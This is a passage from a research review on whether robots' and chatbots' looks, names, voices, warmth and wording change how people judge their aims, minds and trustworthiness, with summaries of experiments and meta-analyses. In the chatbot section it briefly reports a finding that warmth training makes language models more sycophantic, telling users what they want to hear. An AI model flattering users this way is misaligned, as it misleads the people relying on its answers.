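A name such as AquaSentinel can suggest what a machine is for, but people can also judge its aim from what it does. Testing whether appearance changes that judgment requires showing people the same act by agents that look different, then asking about the act rather than the agent's mind in general. Few experiments have done this, and the closest ones compare a robot with a person or measure blame instead of aims.

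### Eight scenes in a kitchen

In *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior*, Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke (2017) showed 90 university students eight pictures of a character called Ellis in a kitchen, each with a one-sentence description. Ellis was a person in the pictures shown to 47 students and a humanoid robot in those shown to the other 43. Four of the pictures showed desirable behaviour and four showed undesirable behaviour.

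The students used seven-point scales to rate how intentional, controllable and desirable each behaviour was. They then rated how plausible seven kinds of cause were, including "a conscious goal". The conscious-goal rating comes closer to measuring purpose attribution than most mind questionnaires do, but it doesn't show what goal the students thought Ellis had.

The average intentionality rating was 4.14 for the person and 4.16 for the robot. Ratings for a conscious goal were also similar for most behaviours.

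| What Ellis does | Goal as a plausible cause: person | Goal as a plausible cause: robot |
|---|---|---|
| Makes a fantastic cake | 6.4 | 5.8 |
| Lies about having cooked the dinner | 5.8 | 5.4 |
| Mops the floor | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Gets a tip from the dinner guests | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| Is happy to be in the kitchen | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Is frustrated over cooking | 2.2 | 3.8 |
| Breaks a glass | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Burns the cake | 1.4 | 2.3 |

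The rating depended much more on what Ellis did than on whether Ellis was a person or a robot. It was lower for burning a cake than for baking one, by 5.0 points for the person and 3.5 for the robot. The largest gap between the person and the robot was 1.6 points.

According to the article's results section, students found three of the four undesirable behaviours less intentional in the robot, but according to its discussion, they found them more intentional. The averages support the discussion. Students rated the desirable behaviours as slightly more intentional in the person (5.40 against 5.00), so for the two overall averages to match, the undesirable ones must have averaged about 2.9 for the person and 3.3 for the robot.

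Thellman and colleagues suggest that people may see robots as more inclined than humans to do bad things on purpose. But the robot's ratings were closer to the middle of the scale for both good and bad behaviours, which could simply mean that the students were less sure about a robot. Some may also have reasoned that a robot only does what it is programmed to do, so even burning a cake is in some sense deliberate.

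Two people watching the same robot may disagree about its intentions considerably more than the published agreement figures suggest. Thellman and colleagues report "excellent" agreement about intentionality, with coefficients of 0.99 for the person and 0.97 for the robot. But these coefficients measure the reliability of the average of more than 40 people's ratings, and averaging hides a lot of individual disagreement. Converted to the reliability of one student's ratings, they are roughly 0.7 for the person and 0.4 for the robot.

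The study has no machinelike robot, so it can't show whether a humanoid body made a difference. The descriptions also left little for appearance to influence, because someone who has read that Ellis "lies about having cooked the dinner" already knows roughly what Ellis was trying to do.

A 2025 study, *The temporal context of eye contact influences perceptions of communicative intent*, tested how the pattern of an agent's eye contact affects whether the agent seems to be trying to communicate. The pattern had much the same effect for humanlike agents and robots. The statistical analysis gave evidence that the effects were equal, which is a stronger result than failing to find a difference.

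Both kinds of agent had eyes built like human ones. According to the study, earlier experiments had found differences between humans and robots, but they used NAO, whose eyes are fixed in place, and Baxter, which has schematic eyes on a screen. A robot that can't move its eyes can't give quite the same glance as a person, so those differences may have arisen because the robots' glances were harder to read rather than because the robots looked less human.

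### Blame for acting and for doing nothing

People often consider intentions when they blame someone, so their judgments of blame are indirect evidence of how they interpret an act. In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (2016), Malle, Scheutz and colleagues used a moral dilemma in which four people will die unless the agent sacrifices one other person. Participants read what the agent chose and judged how much blame it deserved.

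People blamed a human more for sacrificing the one person than for doing nothing, but blamed a robot more for doing nothing. The researchers then varied the picture shown with the robot's description, while keeping the choices and their consequences the same. People still blamed the robot more for doing nothing when it looked mechanical, but not when it looked humanoid.

*Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) offers a possible explanation. It describes a series of more than 80 experiments from which researchers concluded that people judge machines mainly by outcomes and humans more by intentions. Doing nothing has the worse outcome, because four people die instead of one, but acting may be worse when judged by intention, because the agent deliberately kills someone. A humanoid picture may lead people to judge a robot more as they would a person. In the paper's own experiment,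 people judged machines more like humans when they saw them as having more agency, but not when they saw them as having more experience.

On this account, appearance changes how people evaluate the act, but not necessarily what they think the robot was trying to do. If a robot sacrifices one person to save four, its aim is fairly obvious whatever it looks like. Its aim is less clear if it does nothing. People might think that a humanoid robot refused to kill, and that a mechanical one failed to work out what to do. They would then be attributing different purposes to the two robots, which could produce the same blame ratings.

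Neuroscience News' *The Appearance of Robots Affects Our Perception* describes a University of Helsinki study in which a similar dilemma faced a human, a traditional-looking robot, a somewhat humanoid robot called iRobot or a strongly humanoid one called iClooney. People considered the same decision less ethical when a humanoid robot made it than when a human or a traditional-looking robot did. This suggests that a humanlike appearance does not simply lead people to judge a robot as they would a person.

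Some of the discrepancy may arise because judging how ethical a decision is differs from judging how much blame it deserves. The choice of pictures may matter too. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited*, a 2023 paper on how people judge robots' moral decisions, notes that researchers lack robot images suitable for independent replication. With only one or two pictures of each kind of robot, researchers can't easily separate the effect of looking human from the effect of a particular face.

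Outside moral dilemmas, a humanlike appearance can also increase blame. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* cites an experiment by Hinds and colleagues in which people blamed a humanlike robot more than a machinelike one for failing at a task. In the staged crash, however, a name and a voice reduced blame. The same paper cites Kim and Hinds, who found that people gave a robot more of the blame or credit for an outcome when it behaved autonomously, even if that behaviour had not directly contributed to the outcome. Neither of these two cited findings shows what goal people thought the robot had.

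### Varying looks and reliability separately

In *You Look Human, But Act Like a Machine*, Abubshait and Wiese (2017) varied a face's appearance and behaviour independently. They blended a photograph of a man with a picture of a robot head to make two faces, one 80% human and the other 20% human. The face looked left or right, then the letter F or T appeared on one side of the screen, and participants pressed a key to identify the letter.

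Everyone saw both faces. For about half of the participants, the face's gaze matched the letter's location 80% of the time, while for the rest it matched 50% of the time, no better than chance. The researchers measured how much faster people responded when the letter appeared where the face had looked, and asked them to rate, from 1 to 8, whether each face had a mind.

People followed the gaze more strongly when it was reliable. A face looking in the right direction sped up their responses by 26.4 milliseconds when its gaze was reliable and by 15.4 when it was random, a difference with a d of roughly 0.6. The humanlike face had no greater effect than the robotic one.

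The mind ratings showed the opposite pattern. They averaged 6.18 for the humanlike face and 3.14 for the robotic one before the task, and reliability made no significant difference to them before or after it.

However, the experiment's design favored appearance over gaze reliability in the ratings. Each participant could compare the two faces but saw only one level of gaze reliability, and was not told what it was. People who did not know that reliability could vary had little reason to treat it as a sign of a mind. The two faces also looked very different. *Seeing Minds in Others* had earlier reported that people saw no more mind in humanoid robots than in mechanical ones, which suggests that two ordinary robots might have produced a much smaller gap.

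Abubshait and Wiese call the ratings "mind judgments" because people were probably reporting how much each face looked like something with a mind. The raters may not have believed that the faces had minds. If they were rating appearance, the higher score for the more human face is unsurprising.

After the task, the humanlike face's rating had fallen to 5.29 and the robotic face's had risen to 3.63, so the gap had shrunk by almost half. The researchers suggest that the humanlike face's abrupt eye movements disappointed people, while the robotic face seemed more social than they expected. Both faces had also behaved identically for 160 trials, which may have made the difference in appearance seem less important.

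People can follow a gaze without attributing an intention to it. They can learn that a letter usually appears on a particular side without thinking that the face wants to show them where it is. Arrows had a similar effect in the robot-arm experiments. Abubshait and Wiese found that judgments of mind varied with appearance and that gaze following varied with behaviour, but they did not ask participants about goals.

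### Seeing a scene from the robot's side

To work out what an agent is trying to do, people often have to work out what it can see. Psychologists study this with a number on a table that looks like a 9 to the participant but like a 6 from the opposite side. When someone is sitting on that side, some participants answer "6" without being asked to consider that person's view. *In Search of Triggering Conditions for Spontaneous Visual Perspective Taking* reports six studies using this task. Participants took the other person's view most when that person reached for something, less when the person looked at an object, and least when the person was merely present.

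Zhao and Malle (2022) extended this research to robots in seven studies. People also took a robot's perspective when it performed goal-directed actions, but they did so more when it looked highly humanlike, and not at all when it lacked a human appearance. They took a humanlike robot's perspective even if they found it eerie or thought it obviously had no mind. Zhao and Malle's "mere appearance hypothesis" is that a humanlike robot looks enough like a person to trigger a response that people developed for dealing with each other. As in the social-habit account of surface cues, the response does not depend on believing that the robot has a mind.

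Later experiments have challenged the idea that a robot has to look human for people to take its perspective. In *Good to see you R2-D2*, Hu, Xu and colleagues (2025) used figures made of simple shapes and, in a second experiment, a box with mechanical arms and a camera for a head. The figure was turned on its side, so a square at the top or bottom of the screen was to the figure's left or right. Participants pressed a left or right key according to the square's colour. If they responded faster when the correct key matched the square's position from the figure's viewpoint, they had apparently taken its perspective.

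When the figure could both look and reach, people responded about 5 milliseconds faster on matching trials in the first experiment and 10 in the second. Reaching alone had no effect in either experiment, and looking alone had an effect only in the second. In a third experiment, the 10-millisecond advantage appeared when the figure looked before it reached, but not when it reached first. The order matters because something that looks and then reaches seems to be acting on what it has seen.

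These differences are tiny compared with response times of nearly half a second, but the 10-millisecond advantage in the second experiment was fairly consistent across people (standard deviation 8.8 milliseconds). The figure moved only after participants pressed a key, so they may have felt that they were controlling it. Hu and colleagues designed a fourth experiment to rule this out, with a figure that moved before people responded, and they report that people still took its perspective. None of the figures looked human, so the experiments show that a human appearance isn't necessary, though it may still make a difference.

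A machine may only need to look as if it can see for people to take its visual perspective. *The influence of robot appearance on visual perspective taking* (2023) found that a camera could trigger perspective taking as well as humanlike features could. Wahn and Wiese (2025), in *Humans take the visuospatial perspective of robots and objects*, extend the finding to objects that imply someone's presence.

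This could also explain why *People Do not Automatically Take the Level-1 Visual Perspective* (2021) reported a negative result with humanoid robot avatars. Hu and colleagues point out that the avatar's head and face were a single colour, which made it hard to tell where it was looking. But Berio explains in *Try to see it my way* that the tasks also differ, since the negative result concerned which objects a robot can see and the positive one concerned how an object looks to it.

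Perspective taking is nevertheless poor evidence that people attribute aims to a robot. *More Than Meets The Eye* (2024) notes that in earlier research, a robot's apparent mind and its ability to represent its surroundings contributed little, if anything, to perspective taking. It suggests this may be because people saw the robots on a computer screen, without interacting or sharing a space with them. If so, what a robot seems to know or want might matter more to people who work alongside it.

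### When the act is unclear

The experiments suggest that a robot's appearance can change how much mind people see in it without changing which goal they infer, at least when its behaviour is clear. Mind ratings depended on appearance, gaze following and perceived communicative intent depended on behaviour, and moral judgments and perspective taking depended on both. But the claim about goals relies largely on the kitchen and eye-contact studies, and neither compared a humanoid with a machinelike robot and then asked what each was trying to achieve.

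Some findings suggest that a robot's looks could still affect how people see its aims. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* describes an experiment with mock interviews of a very humanlike robot and a less humanlike one. People saw the humanlike robot as a threat only if they heard that it surpassed humans. Appearance and described ability may therefore combine to make a machine seem dangerous. But people can feel threatened by a machine because it might take their job, even if they don't think it wants to harm them.

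Hearing emotional information about a robot can also make it seem more intentional. *Neural dynamics of mental state attribution to social robot faces*, a 2025 study, found this effect both in people's ratings and in their early brain responses to robots' faces. If the information concerns something the robot has done, the effect depends more on the robot's reputation than on its looks.

The clearest counterexample is the small cube that Kawabe and colleagues put eyes on. It moved at random, so people couldn't infer a destination and had few cues other than the position of its eyes, which affected whether it seemed to have intentions. A delivery robot that stops halfway across a road may be almost as hard to interpret, so its appearance could affect whether people think it is waiting for them, looking for an address or broken.

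## Chatbots with a name, a voice or a personality

A chatbot's style is harder to separate from its behaviour than a delivery robot's looks are, because a chatbot acts almost entirely by producing words. Suppose a customer tells a bank's chatbot about a lost card. One version replies "Card blocked." Another replies "I'm so sorry, that must be worrying. I've blocked the card and I'll make sure you get a new one." The second reply is warmer, but it also promises a new card. A customer who thinks the second chatbot is trying harder to help may be responding to that promise rather than to the warm tone.

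A warm tone may also be evidence about the rest of a chatbot's behaviour. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 paper by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher. According to that paper, training large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more inclined to tell users what they want to hear. If so, most users would probably draw the wrong conclusion from a chatbot's warmth.

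*Humanizing Machines* (Xiao, Ng and colleagues, 2025) sorts the humanlike features of chatbots into four kinds: perceptual (such as an avatar), linguistic (such as "I" or "please"), behavioural (such as planning a trip) and cognitive (such as correcting a mistake). A more useful test of whether a cue is only on the surface is whether it changes the content of an answer. Adding a name, a picture or a voice that reads the text aloud doesn't change the content, and neither does replacing "the system" with "I". Warmth, empathy and claims the chatbot makes about itself do change it. Linguistic features can fall into either group, since adding "maybe" to an answer changes its meaning and adding "please" hardly does.

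Klein's (2025) meta-analysis of earlier experiments, as described in *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising* (Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues, 2026), found that humanlike cues in text-based chatbots had a small positive effect, on average, on users' social responses. These responses included attitudes, feelings, rapport, trust and behaviour, so the average is weak evidence about any one of them.

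### The same answers with a voice or an "I"

*Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2024) tested two cues that don't change the content of a chatbot's answers. All seven authors were affiliated with Google. The 2,165 participants, US adults aged 18 to 90, used a simulated chatbot that gave prewritten answers to 20 prewritten questions about medications, health, careers, travel and cooking, such as whether milk is safe to drink two days after its date.

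The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four versions. Half read the answers, while the other half also heard a synthetic female voice read them aloud. Within each half, some people got answers that began "Here's what I found", and the others got answers that began "Here's what the system found". The rest of each answer was the same for everyone.

After each answer, participants rated its accuracy and the risk of relying on it if it was wrong, and said whether they would check it elsewhere. At the end, they rated the system's overall trustworthiness and placed it on five scales: fake to natural, machinelike to humanlike, unconscious to conscious, artificial to lifelike, and incompetent to competent. The anthropomorphism score was the sum of these five ratings.

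| Measure | Adding a voice | "I" instead of "the system" |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropomorphism score | Higher (d ≈ 0.17) | No significant effect |
| Accuracy of the answers | Odds of a higher rating up by about a fifth | No overall effect; odds up about 10% for medications, down about 7% for careers |
| Risk of relying on them | No significant effect | No overall effect; lower for medications, higher for careers |
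| Intention to check them | No overall effect | No overall effect |
| Overall trustworthiness | No significant effect | No significant effect |

The voice made the answers seem slightly more accurate (a d of roughly 0.1, using the same conversion as for Schroeder and Epley's listeners), with the smallest increase for medications. It did not make people trust the system more overall or feel less need to check its answers. Cohn and colleagues sensibly recommend using a voice only when a model is confident that its information is accurate, though the effect behind this advice is very small.

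Some of the accuracy results are also less certain than they look. The published standard error, a measure of an estimate's uncertainty, is about 0.004 for the voice's effect on accuracy but 0.03 for risk, although the same people answered the same number of questions. If the standard errors for accuracy were also about 0.03, the voice's effect would probably still be significant, but the effects of "I" on answers about medications and careers would be much closer to the borderline. Cohn and colleagues suggest that "I" made the system sound like an expert on medications and made its career advice seem more subjective, but the experiment didn't test this explanation.

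Pronouns may still matter. Each answer contained "I" only once, in an opening phrase that participants saw 20 times, and Cohn and colleagues suspect that people stopped noticing it. The rating questions also called the chatbot "the system" in every version, so even the "I" groups kept reading impersonal wording. A chatbot that writes "I think" and "I remember" throughout a conversation might make a different impression, but those phrases would also change what it says.

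The voice comparison has a different problem because people who heard an answer also saw it as text, so they received the same information twice. Repetition or closer attention might make a statement seem more accurate even if the voice doesn't suggest a mind. A fairer comparison would hold the text-only group's attention in some other way, such as by highlighting each word in turn.

People who gave the system a higher anthropomorphism score also found it more trustworthy, even though neither cue changed how trustworthy people found it. As in the car studies, this correlation may mostly reflect differences among the raters. Part of the correlation also comes from the score itself, because one of its five scales runs from incompetent to competent, and people have good reason to trust a competent system.

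Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, tested the same two cues on four generations. Among 1,530 US adults, the voice again raised anthropomorphism and perceived accuracy, while "I" had no overall effect. Participants aged 18 to 26 saw the system as less humanlike, trusted it less and rated its answers as less accurate than older people did. The researchers found no sign that the cues affected the generations differently. If familiarity with talking machines weakens the effect, as Heyselaar's explanation would suggest, the youngest group might have been expected to respond least to the voice.

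Calling a chatbot "David" did not make it seem more humanlike in Reani and colleagues' experiment, so a name on the screen may do even less than a voice. Participants in that experiment and in the ones with "I" and "the system" were not asked what the chatbot was trying to do.

### Warmth, competence and empathy

Kadambi and colleagues deliberately varied the content of a chatbot's replies. Their 115 participants, whose average age was 21, typed questions to the chatbot, which ran on Google's Gemini 2.0 model. For 58 of them, the researchers gave the model hidden instructions to show a minimal, medium or maximal amount of warmth and of competence. For the other 57, they varied affective empathy (sharing the user's feelings) and cognitive empathy (understanding the user's point of view) in the same way.

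Each participant discussed one topic (biology, US history, a healthy lifestyle or relationships) and had two exchanges with each of the nine combinations of levels. That made 18 exchanges per person and more than 2,000 in total. After each pair of exchanges, participants answered ten questions on seven-point scales. The table shows how many points the ratings rose from the minimal to the maximal versions.

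| What the instructions varied | How humanlike | Trust | Usefulness | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 1.31 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Competence | Not significant | 2.31 | 3.02 | 0.41 |
| Affective empathy | 0.49 | Not significant | Not significant | 0.27 |
| Cognitive empathy | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.24 |

Competence had by far the largest effect on trust, but it did not reliably make the chatbot seem more humanlike (p = .23). Warmth had a larger effect on how humanlike the chatbot seemed than on trust.

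These effects are larger than the published effect sizes. Kadambi and colleagues report a d of 0.40 for warmth's effect on humanlikeness and 0.72 for competence's effect on trust. Both figures match the test statistic divided by the square root of its degrees of freedom, which is not the usual definition of d. Dividing the differences by the spread in each person's own ratings, estimated from the published standard errors, gives roughly 1 and 1.7. These values would be lower if the spread also included differences between people. Participants also saw every version, so they could easily compare them.

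A model told to show minimal competence probably gave worse answers, and people who noticed were right to trust it less, so the effect of competence on trust is not evidence of a bias. The effect of warmth on trust looks more like a mistake, but it came partly from the instructions, which associated warmth with "friendliness, trustworthiness, kindness, and sincerity". The warmer versions had therefore been asked to seem trustworthy.

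The instructions also changed more than one quality at a time. Instructions to be more competent raised the chatbot's perceived warmth by 0.86 points. Instructions to show more cognitive empathy raised its perceived competence by 0.80 points but its perceived cognitive empathy by only 0.31. The apparent effect of cognitive empathy on trust may therefore be another effect of competence, since a chatbot that understands what the user is asking will usually give a better answer.

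Most of the gains came between the minimal and medium levels. Raising warmth from minimal to medium added 1.02 points of humanlikeness, but raising it further to maximal made no significant difference. Participants seem to have marked down a cold chatbot more than they rewarded a very warm one. A company whose chatbot is already fairly friendly may gain little by making it friendlier.

In tests by Kadambi and colleagues, a chatbot's competence had no significant effect on how humanlike it seemed, and the effect of its warmth did not depend significantly on its competence. These results don't support their conclusion that the most humanlike chatbots were both competent and warm, and that warmth without competence made a chatbot seem less humanlike.

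Ratings of the chatbot's humanlikeness also varied with the topic of conversation. In the warmth and competence group, people who talked about relationships or lifestyle rated it 4.09, compared with 3.32 among those who talked about biology or history. The other group showed a similar gap (3.92 against 3.24). Trust did not differ by topic. The instructions were the same for every topic, so a user's choice of subject may partly explain why a chatbot seems humanlike, although the chatbot's words also changed with the subject.

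One of the ten questions mentioned intent, but it was about whether the AI could understand the *user's* intent. The instructions came closer to purpose by defining warmth as "perceived intent toward others", which is how psychologists often use the word. A high warmth rating may therefore mean that a participant thought the chatbot meant well, but it may equally be a response to the chatbot's frequent use of exclamation marks.

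Designers often treat a chatbot's manner as a personality. *The Artificial Personality Model* (Dregger, Petz and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 395 people in which a chatbot's designed personality affected users' satisfaction, intention to keep using it and sense of social presence. These outcomes do not directly measure trust or perceived aims, so the findings on how people rated the chatbot's personality are more relevant here. When participants in the third experiment rated the chatbot with an established questionnaire on human personality, the questionnaire's reliability was poor, and extraversion did not emerge as a distinct trait across the studies. People may not perceive a chatbot's persona in the terms they use for each other, so an instruction to "be extraverted" might not produce the impression the designer intended.

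### Who takes ChatGPT's advice

Ratings of trust are only a rough guide to whether people will do what a chatbot suggests. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, measured more directly whether 410 US adults followed a chatbot's advice. In each of 40 rounds, participants decided which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, saw what they believed was ChatGPT's answer and could then change their own.

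The advice really came from people who had done the task earlier. It was right 62% of the time, about as often as the participants themselves. When it conflicted with their first answer, participants switched 58% of the time, but their accuracy hardly changed (62.7% before the advice and 63.1% after it).

Before or after this task, participants rated from 1 to 100 how far ChatGPT has conscious experiences. They also rated its capacity for 20 mental states, which the researchers divided equally between intelligence, such as reasoning, planning, deciding and memory, and experience, such as fear, happiness and hope. Everyone read the same neutral introduction to ChatGPT. This was a sensible precaution because presenting such systems as companions affects the mental capacities people see in them, according to *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People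 Attribute* (2025).

Participants gave ChatGPT an average of 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience. When asked about its consciousness, 43% chose the lowest answer. People who saw more consciousness in ChatGPT were not more likely to take its advice. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.10), and the data were about 50 times more probable if there was no correlation than if there was a positive one.

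Among people who attributed almost no experience to ChatGPT, those who rated its intelligence 10 points higher switched about 3 percentage points more often. People who attributed more experience to it switched less. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that a machine with emotions may seem volatile or biased, and therefore a poor source of facts. Or the two groups may have differed in other ways. Frequent users of companion apps such as Replika attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT and also took less of its advice.

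People who saw more consciousness in ChatGPT said they trusted its advice more in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they didn't follow it more often. An experiment that used only a questionnaire could have led researchers to conclude wrongly that they did.

These results are more consistent with the Iris experiment than they may seem, because Waytz and colleagues' four questions about the car's "mind" were much closer to the intelligence ratings here than to the experience ratings. Neither study gives reason to think that seeming able to feel makes a machine more persuasive on factual matters. The effect might be different for advice about a divorce or a bereavement, as Colombatto and colleagues acknowledge.

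The study did not vary any cue, so it can't show that seeing intelligence in ChatGPT causes people to follow its advice. Someone who has had good answers from ChatGPT for a year has reason to rate it as intelligent and to believe what it says about the population of Colombia. Planning, choosing and deciding are related to purpose, but the analysis combined them with memory and communication. A participant could also think ChatGPT decides well without thinking it cares whether anyone accepts its answer.

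### Ten answers instead of one

If a conversational design encourages people to see a person behind the text, changing the design might make them less likely to do so. A language model generates text by sampling from many possible continuations, so it can answer the same question differently each time, but an ordinary chatbot shows only one answer. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) tested whether showing ten answers at once would make people see the system as less humanlike and trust it more appropriately.

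Nineteen people, nearly all of them graduate students, each considered one question with a single answer from GPT-4, with ten answers, and with ten answers in which similar passages had matching colours. The number of answers had no significant effect on trust or on how humanlike the model seemed. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The participants also had little tendency to anthropomorphize, so there was less for the multiple answers to reduce.

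The interviews suggest that showing people different answers to the same question could backfire. One participant called the model "very lifelike" because its answers differed, and another pointed out that a person asked the same thing ten times would also vary the reply. A third said the many different answers showed that the model had no idea what it was talking about, which was closer to the reaction the researchers had hoped for.

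Agreement between the answers can also mislead. Some participants took it as a sign that the model was right. One question was a puzzle about which of three girls has an elder brother. Eight of the ten answers that Swoopes and colleagues reproduce begin by naming Keira, who is the oldest child in her family and so can't have an elder brother.

### Making answers sound less human

Another approach is to change the wording. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, first needed a way to measure how humanlike a text sounds. They used GPT-2, an older language model, to estimate how probable the text is after "He said" or "She said", compared with "It said":

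score = log [P("He said" or "She said" + text) / P("It said" + text)]

A text that a person would be more likely to say gets a higher score. For instance, "Hello!" scores above zero and a line of computer code scores below zero. Four people familiar with the project judged samples of text, and the texts they considered humanlike had higher scores on average.

Cheng and colleagues then applied the score to more than 400,000 examples from collections of chatbot answers. Most examples recorded which of two answers to the same prompt a person had preferred. People tended to prefer the less humanlike answer, contrary to the common assumption that users want a chatbot to sound like a person. But the two answers usually differed in content as well as tone, so some of the preference may have been for better information. In a user study, people felt that pleasantries such as "happy to help" made answers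 longer and less informative, and that phrases such as "I can imagine that feeling" could be deceptive.

The researchers also trained a model on pairs of answers to favour the less humanlike one. Its tone became less humanlike without a loss of performance, and human raters preferred the results, so developers can reduce this cue with little loss. However, the score measures whether a text sounds like a particular speaker, and a terse, impersonal answer might still lead users to think a powerful mind produced it.

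In *Dehumanizing Machines*, Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues (2025) asked 350 US participants to each read four exchanges between a user and a chatbot, mark whatever seemed humanlike in the chatbot's reply, and rewrite the reply to sound less humanlike. At least one participant found something humanlike in about 80% of the 700 replies.

| What the reply suggested the chatbot had | Share of replies |
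|---|---|
| Feelings or opinions | 46% |
| Social skills | 42% |
| Cognitive abilities | 40% |
| A sense of self | 38% |
| The ability to act in the physical world | 18% |

From these rewrites and earlier research, Cheng and colleagues compiled 28 types of edit. Some affect almost only the style, such as deleting "I" or an exclamation mark, but many others remove content. Participants cut advice, moral judgments and explanations nobody had asked for, because a thorough answer seemed to show thought. One type of edit removes a chatbot's statements about its own abilities, including "I am not designed to diagnose", which would be useful to a user with chest pains.

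Participants also disagreed about what sounds human. Some deleted expressions of uncertainty because they thought only a thinking being has doubts, while others added them so that the chatbot would not appear to hold an opinion. Several corrected spelling and arithmetic because mistakes seemed human. In one reply, the chatbot claimed to have been a "young teenager" some years earlier. A participant who wanted to show that the speaker was a machine changed this to "young AI", which still implies that the chatbot was once young.

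Cheng and colleagues did not test whether the edits work, leaving that to later research. Of the 11 earlier papers they found that proposed such changes, only five had checked whether the changes made people anthropomorphize less. The answer may also change as people get used to chatbots. One participant marked "Great!" as humanlike, then decided it wasn't very humanlike because so many chatbots open with a phrase like that.

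A few participants commented on what the chatbot seemed to want. One thought its customer-service phrases made it sound "eager to please", and another thought it was "attempting to be a friend". These remarks come closer to attributing a purpose to the chatbot than any of the rating scales in the chatbot experiments, but the participants had just been told to look for humanlike qualities and might not have thought of these remarks otherwise. The remarks may also be partly right, since developers generally train chatbots to be helpful and friendly. If so, deleting "I'm sorry" and "happy to help" would remove a sign of what the system's training rewarded without making the system any less likely to tell users what they want to hear.

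## Which cues have the largest effects

The cues are hard to rank by comparing experiments, because experiments on a voice in a driving simulator and on an "I" in a chatbot's answer about milk differ in much more than the cue. A meta-analysis combines many experiments into an average, usually giving larger ones more weight. The main one on robots is *A meta-analysis on the effectiveness of anthropomorphism in human-robot interaction* by Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch (2021). They screened more than 4,800 papers and kept 78 studies, with about 6,000 participants and 187 effects. On average, humanlike features had a medium-sized positive effect (d = 0.50).

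That average combines effects on very different outcomes. The effect on perceived intelligence was 0.65. The effect on trust was 0.73, but its confidence interval was so wide that the true effect may be no larger than the one on perceived intelligence. Roesler and colleagues found no consistent effect on perceived safety, empathy or task performance, so a robot may seem more intelligent to the people working with it without helping them get more done.

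TU Berlin's *Friend or Tool?* (2021) reports that the researchers nevertheless see a lack of evidence for the common belief that humanlike design is essential to trust and acceptance. Although the figure of 0.73 seems to contradict them, the positive findings came most consistently from social robots, such as those in care and education, and results were more mixed where people use robots as tools. This agrees with the industrial experiments, in which a face rarely made people trust a robot more.

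None of the outcome categories covers intentions or goals. The closest is perceived intelligence.

### Movement, speech, looks and descriptions

Roesler and colleagues also calculated average effects for different types of cue. The average was 0.70 for several cues together, 0.65 for movement and 0.58 for communication. Framing alone had an effect of 0.05, which is practically nothing.

Movement is part of what a robot does, and communication often is too, whereas framing leaves its behaviour unchanged. A robot that nods to confirm an instruction, for example, gives feedback that a motionless robot does not. The high averages for movement and communication are therefore weak evidence about surface cues.

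The low figure for framing fits the results for the robot arm introduced as Paul and the face-to-face test of descriptions of NAO, which found no effect. It fits less well with the online test of the same descriptions and the stories about a toy robot, where framing did have an effect. An average near zero can also come from opposite effects that cancel out. For example, one humanlike description made people less willing to donate to a robot's repair.

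The combined effect of several cues is close to that of Iris's name and voice on mind ratings (0.65). But adding cues doesn't always increase the effect. Putting a small humanoid on the dashboard of a talking car did not significantly change trust or blame, and fewer people inferred a human author when they could see the actor as well as hear him.

Xu, Chen and You (2023), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to a Credible and Socially Present Robot*, combined 44 effects on trust and 25 on social presence, the sense of dealing with someone. They searched for research published up to May 2020 and counted chatbots and virtual agents as social robots. Their results are correlations (r), which convert to effect sizes with a standard formula:

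d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

The overall effects are about 0.3 for trust and 0.35 for social presence, well below Roesler and colleagues' averages. The table lists the converted figures for each cue.

| Cue | Effect on trust (d) | Effect on social presence (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Movement | 0.41 to 0.65 | 0.49 to 0.62 |
| Face and gaze | 0.35 to 0.58 | 1.92 |
| Language | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Voice | 0.26 | 0.32 |
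| General appearance | 0.21 to 0.24 | 0.13 to 0.16 |

Some papers reported only that a result was not significant. The lower figure in each range counts those results as zero, and the higher figure leaves them out.

The ranking for social presence depends heavily on a few experiments. The figure of 1.92 comes from a single comparison, in which 24 people saw a robot arm with or without a gaze. The same experiment supplied three of the four effects for movement, and the fourth, from an experiment with 110 people, was close to zero. One study also lowered the figure for appearance, because people felt more social presence with a plain text box than with a stick figure. Without that study, the lower figure for appearance would rise from 0.13 to about 0.37, above the figures for voice and language.

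In the language category, Velner and colleagues (2020) ran a comparison similar to Schroeder and Epley's lively and flat readings. They had the robot NAO speak to 130 people with varied intonation or with none. Intonation made almost no difference to how socially engaging people found the robot (d of roughly 0.07). The experiment didn't measure whether people attributed a mind or purpose to the robot, but it gives some reason to doubt that expressive speech has a large effect when people know a machine is talking.

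Which cue has the largest effect also depends on the outcome. Li combined three experiments with a meta-analysis in a doctoral thesis on consumers and found that visual and verbal cues affect different kinds of perceived humanness. Visual cues make something look more human, which is separate from making it seem to have a humanlike mind.

*亲形式还是亲行为?* ("Form or behaviour?"), a Chinese meta-analysis of 196 effects by 范, 戴 and 徐 (2026), makes a similar distinction. Humanlike looks had a larger effect on consumers' positive emotions and the value they saw in an AI product, while humanlike behaviour, such as a style of speaking, had a larger effect on perceived warmth, trust and willingness to use it. Designers might therefore choose different cues depending on whether they want people to like a robot or rely on it.

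### Adding cues together

Experiments that vary each cue separately can show whether a combination of cues has a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. For Reani and colleagues' investment chatbot, the photograph had an effect of 0.13 on perceived humanlikeness, slightly less than the conversational style (0.18). The version with a photograph, a conversational style and a human name scored 0.35 higher than the version with none of them, which is close to the sum of the separate effects.

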